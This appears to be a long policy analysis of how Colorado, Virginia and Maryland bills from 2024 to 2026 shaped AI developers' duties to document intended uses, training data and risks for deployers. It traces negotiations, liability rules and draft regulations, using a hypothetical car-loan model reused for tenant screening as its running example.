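If dataset cards disappear, the deployer still receives model cards and perhaps the developer's own impact assessment, but has to take them largely on trust. In testimony on the 2024 bill, the Center for Democracy & Technology reported several cases of vendors publishing misleading assessments. Some had assessed themselves and seemed to have picked the most flattering figures. Others had hired outside assessors but given them only part of the relevant data. The organisation wanted independent auditors with full access to carry out the deployers' assessments, but the legislature did not adopt this proposal.

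An assessment might put the car-loan model's error rate at 6% for every ethnic group. The landlord cannot judge this figure without knowing whether the test records included any renters, how many people each group contained, and whether applicants whom lenders had rejected were missing from the data. Lenders never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so a test on accepted borrowers can make a model look fairer than it is. A dataset card should cover all three points, which makes the assessment easier to question. But the developer writes the card too, so it can also be selective, and it does not let the landlord repeat the calculation. To verify the figure, someone needs the test data itself, or the landlord has to compare the scores with how his own tenants pay.

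Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado and a member of the task force, has criticised a premise that both sides shared. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that treating the harms of AI as risks is a choice with consequences. Regulators who take this approach tend to assume that a technology will be used and try to correct its faults, so they rarely ask whether anyone should use it at all. The approach also works poorly for harms that are hard to measure. For example, a developer can measure how often the car-loan model misjudges tenants, but cannot determine by measurement whether a landlord should judge a family by its car payments.

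The public-interest groups shared some of this doubt. They wanted the state to prohibit the sale or use of discriminatory systems outright, because American discrimination law generally does not excuse a company for having taken care. They also wanted people to get explanations they could act on and a right to sue. The developer's documents would still be necessary, because a landlord who has to explain a rejection needs to know what the score measures, and only the developer can tell him. Kaminski's criticism is a reason not to expect documents alone to prevent harm, whichever standard of knowledge a legislature chooses.

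### From the task force to the special session

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations*, published in February 2025 after six meetings, sorts the disputed provisions by how close the two sides were to agreement. It places changes to the information that developers give deployers in the group where consensus "appears achievable" with more time. Members accepted that the concerns were valid but disagreed on the details of the remedy. The report lists trade secrets and the duty of care as areas of firm disagreement.

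This was less progress than it appears, because an agreed list of documents is of little use if the parties cannot agree on what a developer may leave out of them. The report also does not propose wording for the list. Its optimism is still believable, because the public-interest groups had not made the foreseeability of uses one of their main demands.

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 Act, introduced SB 25-318 on 28 April 2025. The Colorado General Assembly's text of the bill drops foreseeable uses from the developer's general statement, leaving intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate ones. It keeps dataset cards and the words "known or reasonably foreseeable" in the item on limitations and discrimination risks. The bill therefore adopted part of the industry's limit on uses but rejected the limit to known risks. It would also have repealed the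 duty of care and the duty to send out notices of discrimination. A developer that withheld information would have had to say so, give its reason and supply the rest.

Some developers would have escaped these duties. A young company with little revenue and investment, whose systems made no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year at first, would not have had to describe its testing. The bill also exempted developers whose scores counted as consumer reports under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, if they complied with that act. The maker of the car-loan model might well have qualified. The maker of a program that checks marketing copy could have avoided a developer's duties by not promoting it for consequential decisions, even if an employer then used it to rank cover letters. This also addressed the problem of prediction, since the developer would not have had to foresee a use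 it had never encouraged, but it would have left the employer without documents.

SB 25-318 lasted a week. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) records that at a Senate committee hearing on 5 May, the Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill, TechNet asked for amendments and the Colorado AFL-CIO was neutral. Rodriguez then asked the committee to postpone his own bill indefinitely, and it agreed by 5 votes to 2. According to The Sum & Substance, TechNet objected that the bill defined "substantial factor" unclearly, allowed only seven days to cure a violation, did not exempt fraud detection and protected trade secrets weakly. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO told the committee that "we gave industry 90% of what they wanted". The change to intended uses does not appear among the reasons for the bill's failure, so the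 vote is poor evidence that this compromise was unworkable.

In July, Consumer Reports (2025) and its allies urged legislators to reject any delay of the 2024 Act. Governor Polis called a special session in August, mainly to fix the state budget, and put the Act on its agenda. This time Rodriguez proposed a much broader duty. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have required every developer to analyse whether intended uses, or "reasonably foreseeable uses or misuses", posed a known or foreseeable risk of breaking the state's consumer-protection or anti-discrimination laws. Developers would also have had to list intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and describe their steps to address the risks they identified.

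The four texts differ in more than the word "foreseeable":

| | Uses to list | Legal or discrimination risks to disclose | Data documentation | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Foreseeable; known harmful | Known or foreseeable, from intended uses | Summary; dataset cards as an example | Trade secrets, legal protection, security |
| Associations' draft, December 2024 | Intended and contracted, subject to review | Known, from intended and contracted uses | No mention of dataset cards | The same, plus confidential or proprietary information; must give a reason |
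| SB 25-318, April 2025 | Intended; known harmful | As in the 2024 Act | As in the 2024 Act | As in the 2024 Act; must give a reason |
| SB 25B-004, August 2025 | Intended; foreseeable misuses | Known or foreseeable, from intended uses and foreseeable uses or misuses | No separate item | None stated |

The August bill widened the developer's analysis but did not mention model cards, dataset cards or a summary of training data. A deployer such as a landlord would have received a fuller account of what could go wrong, but possibly less material for checking it. He would still have received some technical detail, because the bill required developers to supply whatever information deployers needed for their own duties. One of those duties was to tell each affected person which personal characteristics, up to twenty, had most influenced the result.

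Its most novel provision connected the documents to liability. Developer and deployer would have been jointly liable when the deployer's use of the system led to a violation of law, so an injured party could have pursued either for the whole amount. The developer could have avoided liability if the violation resulted from misuse that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent. It would also have had to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse or that it had specifically disallowed it in its disclosures. This reverses the incentive that a "known" standard creates. A developer that considered tenant screening and wrote "not for tenant screening" would have gained part of a defence, while one that avoided considering it would have had to argue that the use was not reasonably foreseeable. Developers might have responded by prohibiting nearly every use, but a prohibition on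 tenant screening would not have been enough by itself if they had kept selling to landlords.

The Colorado General Assembly's version of the bill with committee amendments exempted developers that openly distribute all the components of a system, but kept the duties on foreseeable misuse. Government Technology reported that more than 50 civil society organisations supported the bill. Business and technology groups preferred House Bill 1008, according to The Sum & Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025). Plural Policy's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2025), describes House Bill 1008 as relying on existing consumer law and on telling people when they were dealing with an AI system.

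Negotiators reached a tentative deal on Sunday 24 August, but it collapsed the next day. The Colorado Sun (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to disagreement over how liable developers and deployers should be for discrimination. Rodriguez said that business, consumer, labour and education groups had come together but that "big tech" rejected the liability. He replaced the bill's contents with a delay of the 2024 Act to 30 June 2026, and Brianna Titone, a House sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest. In 2026 the legislature passed a law that requires developers to document intended uses and harmful or inappropriate ones. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the law's developer duties as less extensive than those of the 2024 Act.

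## Virginia and Maryland: system cards instead of dataset cards

By early 2025, business associations had not succeeded in striking dataset cards from Colorado's 2024 Act, but that February Virginia's legislature passed a bill that did not mention dataset cards. HB 2094, sponsored by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a former technology lawyer, would have had developers document high-risk systems through "artifacts such as system cards or predeployment impact assessments". It did not require any summary of training data. The bill passed both chambers narrowly, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March.

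### What developers in Virginia would have had to write

Under the final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a developer could not supply a high-risk system without a statement of its intended uses. In Colorado, the equivalent statement had to list foreseeable uses. The Virginia developer also had to document:

- the system's "known or reasonably known" limitations, including known or foreseeable discrimination risks from its intended uses
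- its purpose, benefits and intended outputs
- how the developer had evaluated it, before supplying it, for performance and for mitigation of discrimination
- the developer's measures against discrimination risks, including those from a "reasonably foreseeable deployment"
- how a person should use it, not use it, and monitor it.

"Reasonably known" is an unusual phrase, and the bill did not define it. Nor did it define "system card" or "predeployment impact assessment".

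The developer also had to give the deployer enough information to complete its own impact assessment, "to the extent feasible and necessary". This included any relevant impact assessment the developer had completed. A car lender might therefore have received the kind of internal analysis Microsoft's customers may never see.

Virginia would have required these documents for fewer systems than Colorado. Its definition of high-risk AI covered only systems "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision or to be a substantial factor in one. A program built to write marketing copy would not have become high-risk because an employer used it to rank applicants. A substantial factor also had to be the principal basis for the decision, which meant that no human reviewed the output or gave it meaningful consideration. A developer that sold its model for use alongside a human underwriter could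 have argued that it owed no documents. The bill may not have covered job applicants. It listed "access to employment" as a consequential decision, but WilmerHale notes that its definition of "consumer" excluded people acting in an employment context.

### How training data disappeared from the bill

Maldonado's first version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), which she filed on 7 January, required developers to describe how they governed their training datasets and how they had examined data sources for suitability and bias. It named model cards as a form of documentation. The House substitute of 27 January reduced the training-data requirements to a "high level summary" of the checks for bias. The Senate committee draft of 12 February deleted the summary requirement and replaced "model cards" with "system cards". The final text kept both changes.

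The introduced bill required the deployer's impact assessment to cover seven items, and the final text added an eighth, an analysis of the system's validity and reliability. For a credit score, validity means roughly that the score measures the risk of default among the people the lender is scoring. A lender can check this against its customers' repayments, but the bill required the first assessment before deployment. Unless the lender could run the model on past customers, it would have had only the developer's evidence.

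For a finance company that buys the car-loan model and has no exemption, the difference looks like this:

| What the lender wants to know | Under HB 2094 | What a dataset card would have added |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is for, and its limitations | Required | Uses for which the data is unfit |
| How the developer tested it | A description, without the results | Who was in the test records, if the card covers them |
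| Where the training records came from, and who is missing from them | Not required | Both |
| How the developer checked its sources for bias | Only if the check counts as a mitigation measure | The checks and the known gaps |
| How to use and monitor the system | Required | Little |
| What the developer's own impact assessment found | Required if one exists, where feasible and necessary | Nothing |

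The lender could have tried to get the missing information through a catch-all item, which covered anything "reasonably necessary" for understanding the outputs and monitoring for discrimination. The new field on validity would have helped its case, but the other fields covered only input data and data the lender had used to customise the system. A court might also have concluded from the deletion of the data item that the legislature meant to leave training data out.

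Virginia's bill improved on Colorado's rules for withholding by requiring a developer that withheld required information, for example as a trade secret, to say so and give its reason. But this rule covered only information that the bill required, so a developer that wrote nothing about its training data would not have had to notify the lender of the omission.

### The earlier draft: whatever is in the files

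A year earlier, Maldonado had tried a different test in the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024). A substitute drafted for a House committee would have required developers to write a statement of intended uses, a summary of how they had evaluated performance, and an account of known limitations and foreseeable discrimination risks. Developers would also have had to supply whatever the deployer's impact assessment reasonably required, but only from information in their "possession, custody, or control".

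This test is easier to apply than "feasible and necessary", because an investigator can search a company's files. It could also have given the lender more than HB 2094 did. A developer with a dataset card would have had to hand it over if the assessment reasonably required it, unless the developer called the card confidential or proprietary, which the draft allowed. But a developer that had never written a card would have had nothing to hand over, which would have discouraged it from writing one. The limit to known risks in the Colorado associations' proposal creates the same incentive. Under HB 2094, the documents had to "enable" the deployer to complete its assessment, so a developer might have had to write something new.

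### Maryland's ten items and TechNet's definition

The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1331* (2025), which Delegate Qi introduced on 7 February 2025, went further than Colorado's Act. It listed ten items for a "standardized disclosure" to purchasers. One item covered known and reasonably foreseeable uses *and misuses*, and the discrimination risks arising from them. The landlord who screens tenants with the car-loan model would have received an account of those risks, which Colorado's Act did not require. Three more items covered the training data: a summary of it, the developer's governance measures, and the developer's checks on the suitability and possible biases of the sources.

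The bill also called for model cards, dataset cards or existing impact assessments, where feasible. Read literally, this requirement applied only to intended uses, benefits and outputs, but the cross-reference looks like a mistake and was probably meant to point to the information that deployers needed for their impact assessments. The bill defined a dataset card as a file on how to use a dataset responsibly and on its potential biases. It defined a model card as a file with information about "discoverability, reproducibility, and sharing". That definition left out error rates, affected groups and intended uses, which are the main things a lender would look for in a model card.

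TechNet (2025) opposed Maryland's bill in a letter of 28 February, nine days after Virginia's Senate had passed HB 2094. It wanted to make the definitions "more interoperable with other states' proposed legislation", and its suggested definition of a high-risk system matches Virginia's, including the list of 19 excluded technologies. It asked Maryland to delete every mention of "dataset card" and to replace "model card" with "system card". Developers would make the system card available to deployers and other developers, and it would contain information "necessary to assist in completion of an impact assessment".

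TechNet's definition gives the document's purpose but leaves its contents to the developer. Mitchell and colleagues' model card has nine sections, so a reader can see when one is blank. Even Maryland's brief definition of a dataset card required the developer to include the potential biases of the data. TechNet's definition does not mention the components, safeguards or whole-system tests that distinguished Meta's system cards from model cards. An ordinary model card would meet the definition, and marketing material with a page of test results might too.

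The deployer could object that the card lacks something necessary, but only if it knew what was missing. If the card for the car-loan model omits the fact that the test left out rejected applicants, the lender can copy the error rate into its assessment under "metrics" and has no obvious reason to ask for more.

What is "necessary" also depends on what the assessment requires, so TechNet's proposed cuts to the assessment would each have reduced what a system card had to contain. TechNet asked Maryland to delete the words "an analysis of" from the field on discrimination risks and to accept a summary of the inputs, outputs and customisation data. It also asked to insert "material" after "foreseeable" in eight places, which would have excluded minor risks. Two months earlier, TechNet had asked Colorado to limit the duty to known risks, but it did not ask Maryland to do the same.

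TechNet proposed no changes to the three training-data items in Maryland's list, and wrote that a summary or categories of data would suffice throughout the bill. Even with TechNet's amendments, the lender would have received a summary of the training data and a description of the checks for bias. The open-ended system card mattered more in Virginia's bill, because no item on that bill's list covered training data.

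The case for flexibility is reasonable. A developer could have followed Maryland's definition of a model card exactly and produced a useless file, which shows how badly a legislature can specify a format. The most useful information also varies by product. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model may know little about that model's training data, and the employer may learn more from a description of the filters and the human review. A test based on need can also cover information that nobody thought to list, and a single document could serve several states.

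Most of these arguments support letting developers choose the form of their documentation, which HB 1331 largely did already. A developer could have covered all ten items in one system card. The hiring-tool example is harder to answer, because a developer cannot summarise data it has never seen, but the bill could have let the developer write "unknown" and name the company that made the model.

Virginia's HB 2094 could also have required data documentation within the same structure. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 936* (2025) follows it almost item by item, including the limit to intended uses, but requires developers to summarise how they checked data sources for bias. It names dataset cards, but joins them with "or" to model cards and other impact assessments, which would have let a developer supply an impact assessment and no dataset card.

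### Opposition from EPIC and the governor

Consumer advocates also opposed HB 2094. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Virginia's senators on 16 February to oppose the bill unless they amended it. EPIC (2025) asks for eight changes, none of which concerns training data or the choice of card. Its main complaint is about who could escape the bill. It asks for tighter definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor", protection for workers, and fewer exemptions for whole organisations. It also asks for a ban on discriminatory tools, no presumption of care for companies that met the bill's requirements, a firmer right of appeal, and a right for consumers to sue. Consumer Reports (2025) took the same position, warning that the bill's loopholes would lead to low compliance.

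One of EPIC's demands bears directly on documentation, because the bill let companies withhold trade secrets and other protected information even from the attorney general, the only official who could enforce it. The final text did require companies to tell the attorney general when they withheld a trade secret, but a developer that called its data a trade secret could still have kept the attorney general from checking its system card against that data. EPIC's objections to the bill's scope are more serious, because the contents of a system card do not matter if the developer can decide that it need not write one. EPIC's *(Maryland) H.B. 1331*, by contrast, is testimony supporting Qi's bill, which it commends for avoiding many pitfalls of similar bills elsewhere.

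Virginia Governor Youngkin vetoed HB 2094. In *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argues that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protect consumers. He calls the bill a "rigid framework" for a fast-moving industry, says it would be especially onerous for small firms and startups without large compliance departments, and predicts that Virginia would lose jobs, investment and access to new technology.

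The governor's point about small firms has some force. Colorado's 2024 Act and Maryland's HB 1331 both exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some duties, and HB 2094 had no such exemption. "Rigid" is a poor description of its documentation duty, though, since developers could choose the format and much of the content. That freedom can be a burden for a startup, which would have to work out what information a customer's assessment needs, whereas a fixed form would list it. In arguing from existing law, the governor also overlooked what the documentation duty would have added. A discrimination statute can make a lender liable for a biased model, but he did not name any law requiring the developer to tell the lender what was in it. The House sustained the veto on 2 April, as VPAP's *HB2094* (2025) records.

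### Neither approach returned in 2026

The Maryland General Assembly (2025) lists a first reading and a committee hearing on 4 March 2025 for HB 1331, but no vote. Qi's bill, described in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), is about chatbots.

Virginia seemed more promising after Democrats won full control of the state government in November 2025. That month, Maldonado told Fisher Phillips that she would bring back a version of HB 2094 limited to health care (*Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). But legislators dropped most of the session's AI bills or postponed them to 2027, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). Many cited President Trump's executive order, which threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia's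 share was nearly $1.5 billion. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chairs the House technology committee, also thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound.

A bill that Maldonado co-sponsored shows how little disclosure legislators were proposing by then. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 713* (2026) would have required developers of large, adaptable models to disclose seven facts in their terms of service, including the model's name, its supported languages and a link to those terms. The only required fact about training data was the date of the latest update. The bill did not require developers to disclose intended uses, limitations or risks. LegiList's *HB 713* (2026) records that the bill failed on 18 February, and a Senate committee had already carried its companion bill over to the next session.

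Virginia's legislature ordered a study of independent organisations that would verify AI systems. Hayes told Radio IQ that he had turned his bill into a study because of the threat to broadband funding (*Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia*, 2026). Under both states' bills, the developer writes the system card and nobody checks it, a problem that outside verifiers could address. But the standards named in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) concern preventing personal injury and property damage, not discrimination.

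## Colorado's 2026 Act: intended uses and known harms

In 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law. From 1 January 2027, developers must document a system's intended uses and the harms they know of. They do not have to describe uses that are merely foreseeable.

The Colorado AI Policy Work Group, with Governor Polis's support, proposed a replacement on 17 March 2026 (Mondaq, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, 2026). Its draft (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026) used the term *covered ADMT*, meaning automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision. This term replaces "high-risk AI system" in the final act.

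In April, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the 2024 Act (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The US Justice Department intervened and challenged a provision on diversity, which the 2026 Act omits (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026). It was probably the clause, reproduced in Orrick's *Colorado AI Act Amended*, that let companies use AI to widen an applicant pool to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

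Senator Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 four days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed the act on 14 May. The working group had published its framework before xAI sued, so the lawsuit explains the act's quick passage better than it explains the act's contents. The 2024 duties had been due to begin on 30 June, but Mills reported in October that enforcement was still on hold.

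### What the developer owes each deployer

Section 6-1-1702 of the signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), lists five items that a developer must make available to each deployer, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand. They fill the first five rows below, and the other rows cover three related duties:

| 2026 Act | Counterpart in the 2024 Act | Change |
|---|---|---|
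| General statement of intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses | Foreseeable uses; known harmful or inappropriate uses | Narrower |
| Categories of training data, including personal data, as far as the developer knows them | High-level summary of the type of data | Much the same |
| Known limitations, including known risks and circumstances that rule out using the system | Known or foreseeable limitations, including discrimination risks from intended uses | Known ones only; no mention of discrimination |
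| Instructions for use, monitoring and human review | How to use, not use and monitor | Human review added |
| Information the deployer needs for its notices to consumers | Information the deployer needs for all its duties, including the impact assessment | Narrower |
| Telling the deployer when the developer withholds information | None | Added |
| Notice of material updates and of changes to intended uses, limitations or risk mitigation | Notice of discrimination risks within 90 days | Wider trigger, no fixed deadline |
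| Keeping records for three years | No set period | Added |

The legislature dropped the rest of the 2024 list. Developers no longer have to describe how they evaluated the system, how they governed the training data, or what they did about discrimination. The new act does not mention model cards or dataset cards, and it does not require a public website statement or impose a duty of reasonable care. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC objects that the act removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The most serious loss for deployers is probably the description of how the system was evaluated, because without it a car lender could receive every required document and still not know whether anyone had compared the car-loan model's errors across ethnic groups.

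The Act adopted the limit to known risks that the business associations had requested in December 2024. In the developer's duties, the "should have known" standard remains only in the definition of a material update, which is a change that the developer "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to affect the system's intended use or its performance in that use. A developer that retrains the car-loan model on new records therefore cannot avoid giving notice by failing to check whether the scores have shifted.

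The associations wanted developers to disclose only the known risks of *intended* uses, but the item on limitations covers known risks whether or not the use was intended. If a tenants' group sends the developer evidence of wrongful rejections, the evidence belongs in the documents even if the developer intended the model only for car loans. The evidence probably also counts as a change to the system's limitations, so the developer would have to notify deployers within a "reasonable time". Under the 2024 Act, the same evidence would not have started the 90-day period for notices. But the new notice goes only to deployers, not to the attorney general, and developers may disagree about how long is reasonable.

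The documents also serve a different purpose because, as Arnold & Porter explain, deployers no longer have to complete impact assessments or run a risk-management programme, and mainly have to inform people. A deployer must give notice that it uses covered ADMT and, within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, explain what part the system played. It must also offer a way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The deployer owes these last details only "to the extent" that the developer has supplied them, so if the developer's documents leave them out, a rejected tenant may not learn them.

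A rejected applicant may also ask for human review, which the deployer must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The catch-all item covers what the deployer needs for its notices under § 6-1-1704, but the right to human review is in § 6-1-1705, so the lender would have to argue that the main factors belong in the developer's instructions for human review.

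### Which deployers can claim the documents

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law are mostly exempt, except when they act as employers. Their contractors are also mostly exempt for the services they provide to these organisations. A company that sells a hospital a scheduling or triage model as such a contractor therefore owes the hospital no documents under the act.

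Subsections (3) and (5) of § 6-1-1702 limit the disclosure duties for everyone else. Subsection (3) applies them "only for a deployer's use" of a system that a company marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed to materially influence a consequential decision. If an employer uses the marketing-copy program to rank cover letters, the employer becomes a deployer of covered ADMT, but the program's maker does not owe the employer these disclosures because it never offered the program for any consequential decision.

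The landlord's right to the documents is less clear. The developer sold the car-loan model for lending, a type of consequential decision. Read literally, the Act might therefore entitle every deployer to the documents, including a landlord who screens tenants with the model. The developer would reply that "for a deployer's use" ties the duty to each particular use, and that it never offered the model for tenant screening.

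Under subsection (5), section 6-1-1702 applies when a developer creates a system intended, documented or marketed for consequential decisions, or when it becomes aware that customers are using the system for such decisions in a manner consistent with its "intended and contracted uses". The first trigger again fits the car-loan model. The second seems aimed at products that the developer did not create for such decisions, and it helps the developer's argument because it does not cover unintended uses. If landlords ask the support desk how to upload rental applications, the developer has no new duty, even though it now knows about the use.

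A court could accept either reading, though the narrower one fits better with the act's later liability rules. But the narrower reading would have the strange result that, once the tenants' group has sent its evidence, the car lender would receive a document about the model wrongly rejecting good tenants, while the landlord who is rejecting them would not.

He might have a better claim against the reseller who supplied the scores. The act defines a developer to include anyone who "offers, sells, leases, licenses" a covered ADMT, so a reseller that markets the scores to landlords has its own duty to document them. But the reseller may know very little about the model, and the act requires it to document categories of training data only "to the extent known".

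### Liability for discrimination

The general statement of uses in the 2024 Act mainly informed deployers. Under the 2026 Act, a system's intended uses also determine who can be liable when its output leads to unlawful discrimination.

Section 6-1-1707 states that people can sue developers as well as deployers under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and that courts must divide the fault between the two. It does not create a new kind of claim. Suppose a court awards $100,000 to applicants whom a car lender rejected, and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer for a biased model and 40% to the lender for an unreasonable cut-off score. The developer's share is $60,000. Existing law determines whether the applicants could collect the whole sum from either company, because the act does not add the joint liability that caused the deal to fail in August 2025.

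The developer shares liability under this section only if the deployer used the system in a manner that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". This protection applies even if the developer could have foreseen another use, took no steps to prevent it, and did not supply the required documents. The developer may still face claims under product liability and other existing law, which the act preserves.

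The section also restricts *indemnities*, contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's liability. For example, a software company might sell a hiring tool on condition that the employer covers any discrimination claim against the company. The act voids such a clause where it shifts the cost of a party's own discriminatory acts or omissions. Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of this change. However, a clause protecting a developer can remain valid if the developer complied with § 6-1-1702 and the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended, marketed or contracted for.

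| Use | Developer's liability under § 6-1-1707 | Clause making the deployer pay for the developer's own fault |
|---|---|---|
| A car lender uses the car-loan model as the manual describes | Its share of the fault | Void |
| A landlord screens tenants, and the developer never offered this | None | Can stand if the developer complied with § 6-1-1702 |
| The same, but the developer's sales staff pitched the scores to landlords | Its share of the fault | Void |
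| An employer ranks cover letters with a program for marketing copy | None | Can stand if the developer complied with § 6-1-1702 |

Under this exception, a developer that documents its product carefully has a better chance of recovering its legal costs from a customer who misused it. The 2024 Act offered a different benefit, a presumption of reasonable care for developers that complied. The 2026 Act has no such presumption, and compliance with it is no defence to a violation of other laws. The exception helps a developer only if it has a contract with the customer, and it has none with a landlord who bought the scores from a reseller.

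### How a usage policy can take a chatbot outside the act

The definition of ADMT excludes some tools altogether. One exclusion covers tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. Another covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content. The second exclusion has two conditions:

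- nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision
- an acceptable use policy prohibits the use of its output in such a decision.

The developer has to meet both conditions. A company whose usage policy bans using its chatbot for hiring decisions, but which advertises it to recruiters as a way to rank applicants, fails the first, while a company that never mentions recruitment but has no such ban fails the second. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to fall outside the act if their providers configure and govern them properly.

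This large exclusion requires little text from the developer. The act does not require the developer to enforce the policy, look for customers who break it, or explain why it rules out these decisions. The car-loan developer could not use the exclusion, because it sells its product's scores to lenders. The exclusion also does not clearly extend to a language model inside someone else's hiring tool. A developer that licenses its model for that tool has contracted for a consequential decision, regardless of its general policy. But a component's developer is exempt from the duties if the toolmaker builds the component in without the developer's "actual knowledge", which gives developers another reason not to ask customers what they are building.

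The outcome is less clear if an employer ignores the policy and has a chatbot rank job applicants. The first condition refers to technology not "intended by a person" for consequential decisions, and the employer is a person. On that reading, the employer's own plan defeats the exclusion, and it owes applicants the usual notices. If only the developer's intentions counted, the employer could avoid the notices by breaking its contract with the developer, which a court is unlikely to accept. Even if the employer's plan defeats the exclusion, the chatbot's developer would probably owe the employer no documents under subsection (3) and would have no liability under § 6-1-1707, unless it had itself configured or offered the chatbot for hiring.

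### Broad and narrow statements of intended use

A developer's lawyers will therefore want a short list of intended uses. If the card for the car-loan model lists only "scoring applicants for car loans", the deployer bears the liability for claims from tenants, job applicants and insurance customers. The sales department will want a longer list, because each use the developer removes loses it customers who care about legal risk. A landlord's lawyer, for example, would notice that tenant screening is missing and that the landlord would bear the entire liability for it, and would probably tell him to buy something else.

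The developer also cannot keep those customers by prohibiting a use in the card and then promoting it in a sales pitch. The verbs in § 6-1-1707 are joined by "or", so any one of them can establish an intended use. One email that offers the scores to a property company may count as marketing. An engineer who sets up an import for rental applications may have configured the system for tenant screening, even if the card prohibits it. A developer that wants the benefit of a narrow statement has to ensure that its sales and support staff don't offer or set up the system for other uses.

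A large deployer, such as an employer with thousands of applicants, can insist that the contract name hiring as a use, so that the developer shares the fault if the tool discriminates. A landlord with ten flats accepts the developer's standard terms, or buys tenant scores from a reseller and never sees them.

The outcome for the people these systems judge depends on whether the deployer knew which uses the developer had ruled out. Placing the whole liability on a landlord is fair if he read "not for tenant screening" and went ahead, but much harder to defend if subsection (3) means that nobody had to send him the document. The landlord can change his cut-off score or stop using the model, but only the developer can retrain it, and this division of liability gives the developer little financial reason to correct the model for unintended uses.

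The act weakens one objection to limiting disclosure to known harms, namely that the limit discourages testing. A developer that knows of harm to tenants benefits from documenting it, because a warning against tenant screening is good evidence that the developer did not intend that use. Developers are therefore likely to write many prohibitions, but they have less reason to say which ones are based on tests.

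### Enforcement and the period for cure

Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation duties, through Colorado's general consumer-protection law. If he thinks the violation can be cured, he must first send the developer a notice of violation, and the developer has 60 days to fix it. The notice requirement expires on 1 January 2030.

A developer can usually cure a documentation violation by sending the missing information. If it forgot to describe its training data, it could do so within the 60 days and face no action, though this would not help anyone whom a lender had rejected in the meantime. The attorney general may skip the cure period if the developer violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. Since the act mostly requires developers to disclose what they know, many serious omissions could count as knowing violations. If the developer has the tenants' group's letter on file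 but left the harm out of its documents, it will find it hard to describe the omission as an oversight. It could still argue that it knew about the harm but did not know that the law required it to disclose it.

The three-year record rule should help settle such cases. Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and the notices they sent, so an investigator can establish what a deployer had received by a given date. The rule does not expressly cover test results or complaints, which are the best evidence of what a developer knew.

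The state appears to expect few investigations. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has filed against developers and deployers and how many cure periods he has offered. Those figures will be the first public evidence of whether anyone checks the documents.

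### The attorney general's draft rules

Rulemaking could resolve much of the uncertainty in § 6-1-1702. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal comments until 13 July 2026 and filed proposed rules on 11 August. An interim draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

The August text, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make the general statement more useful. The developer would have to name the types of consequential decision for which it intends the system, and those for which it does not intend it or knows it to be inappropriate or harmful. The act covers seven domains, so the car-loan developer could write "lending" in the first list and go through the other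 six for the second. The landlord would find housing among the unintended uses. That is most of what he would have learned from the "foreseeable uses" under the 2024 Act, and the developer would not have had to predict anything. The developer would also welcome the second list as evidence in its favour. A developer might still object that the act requires it to list only known harmful or inappropriate uses, and that a use can be unintended without being either.

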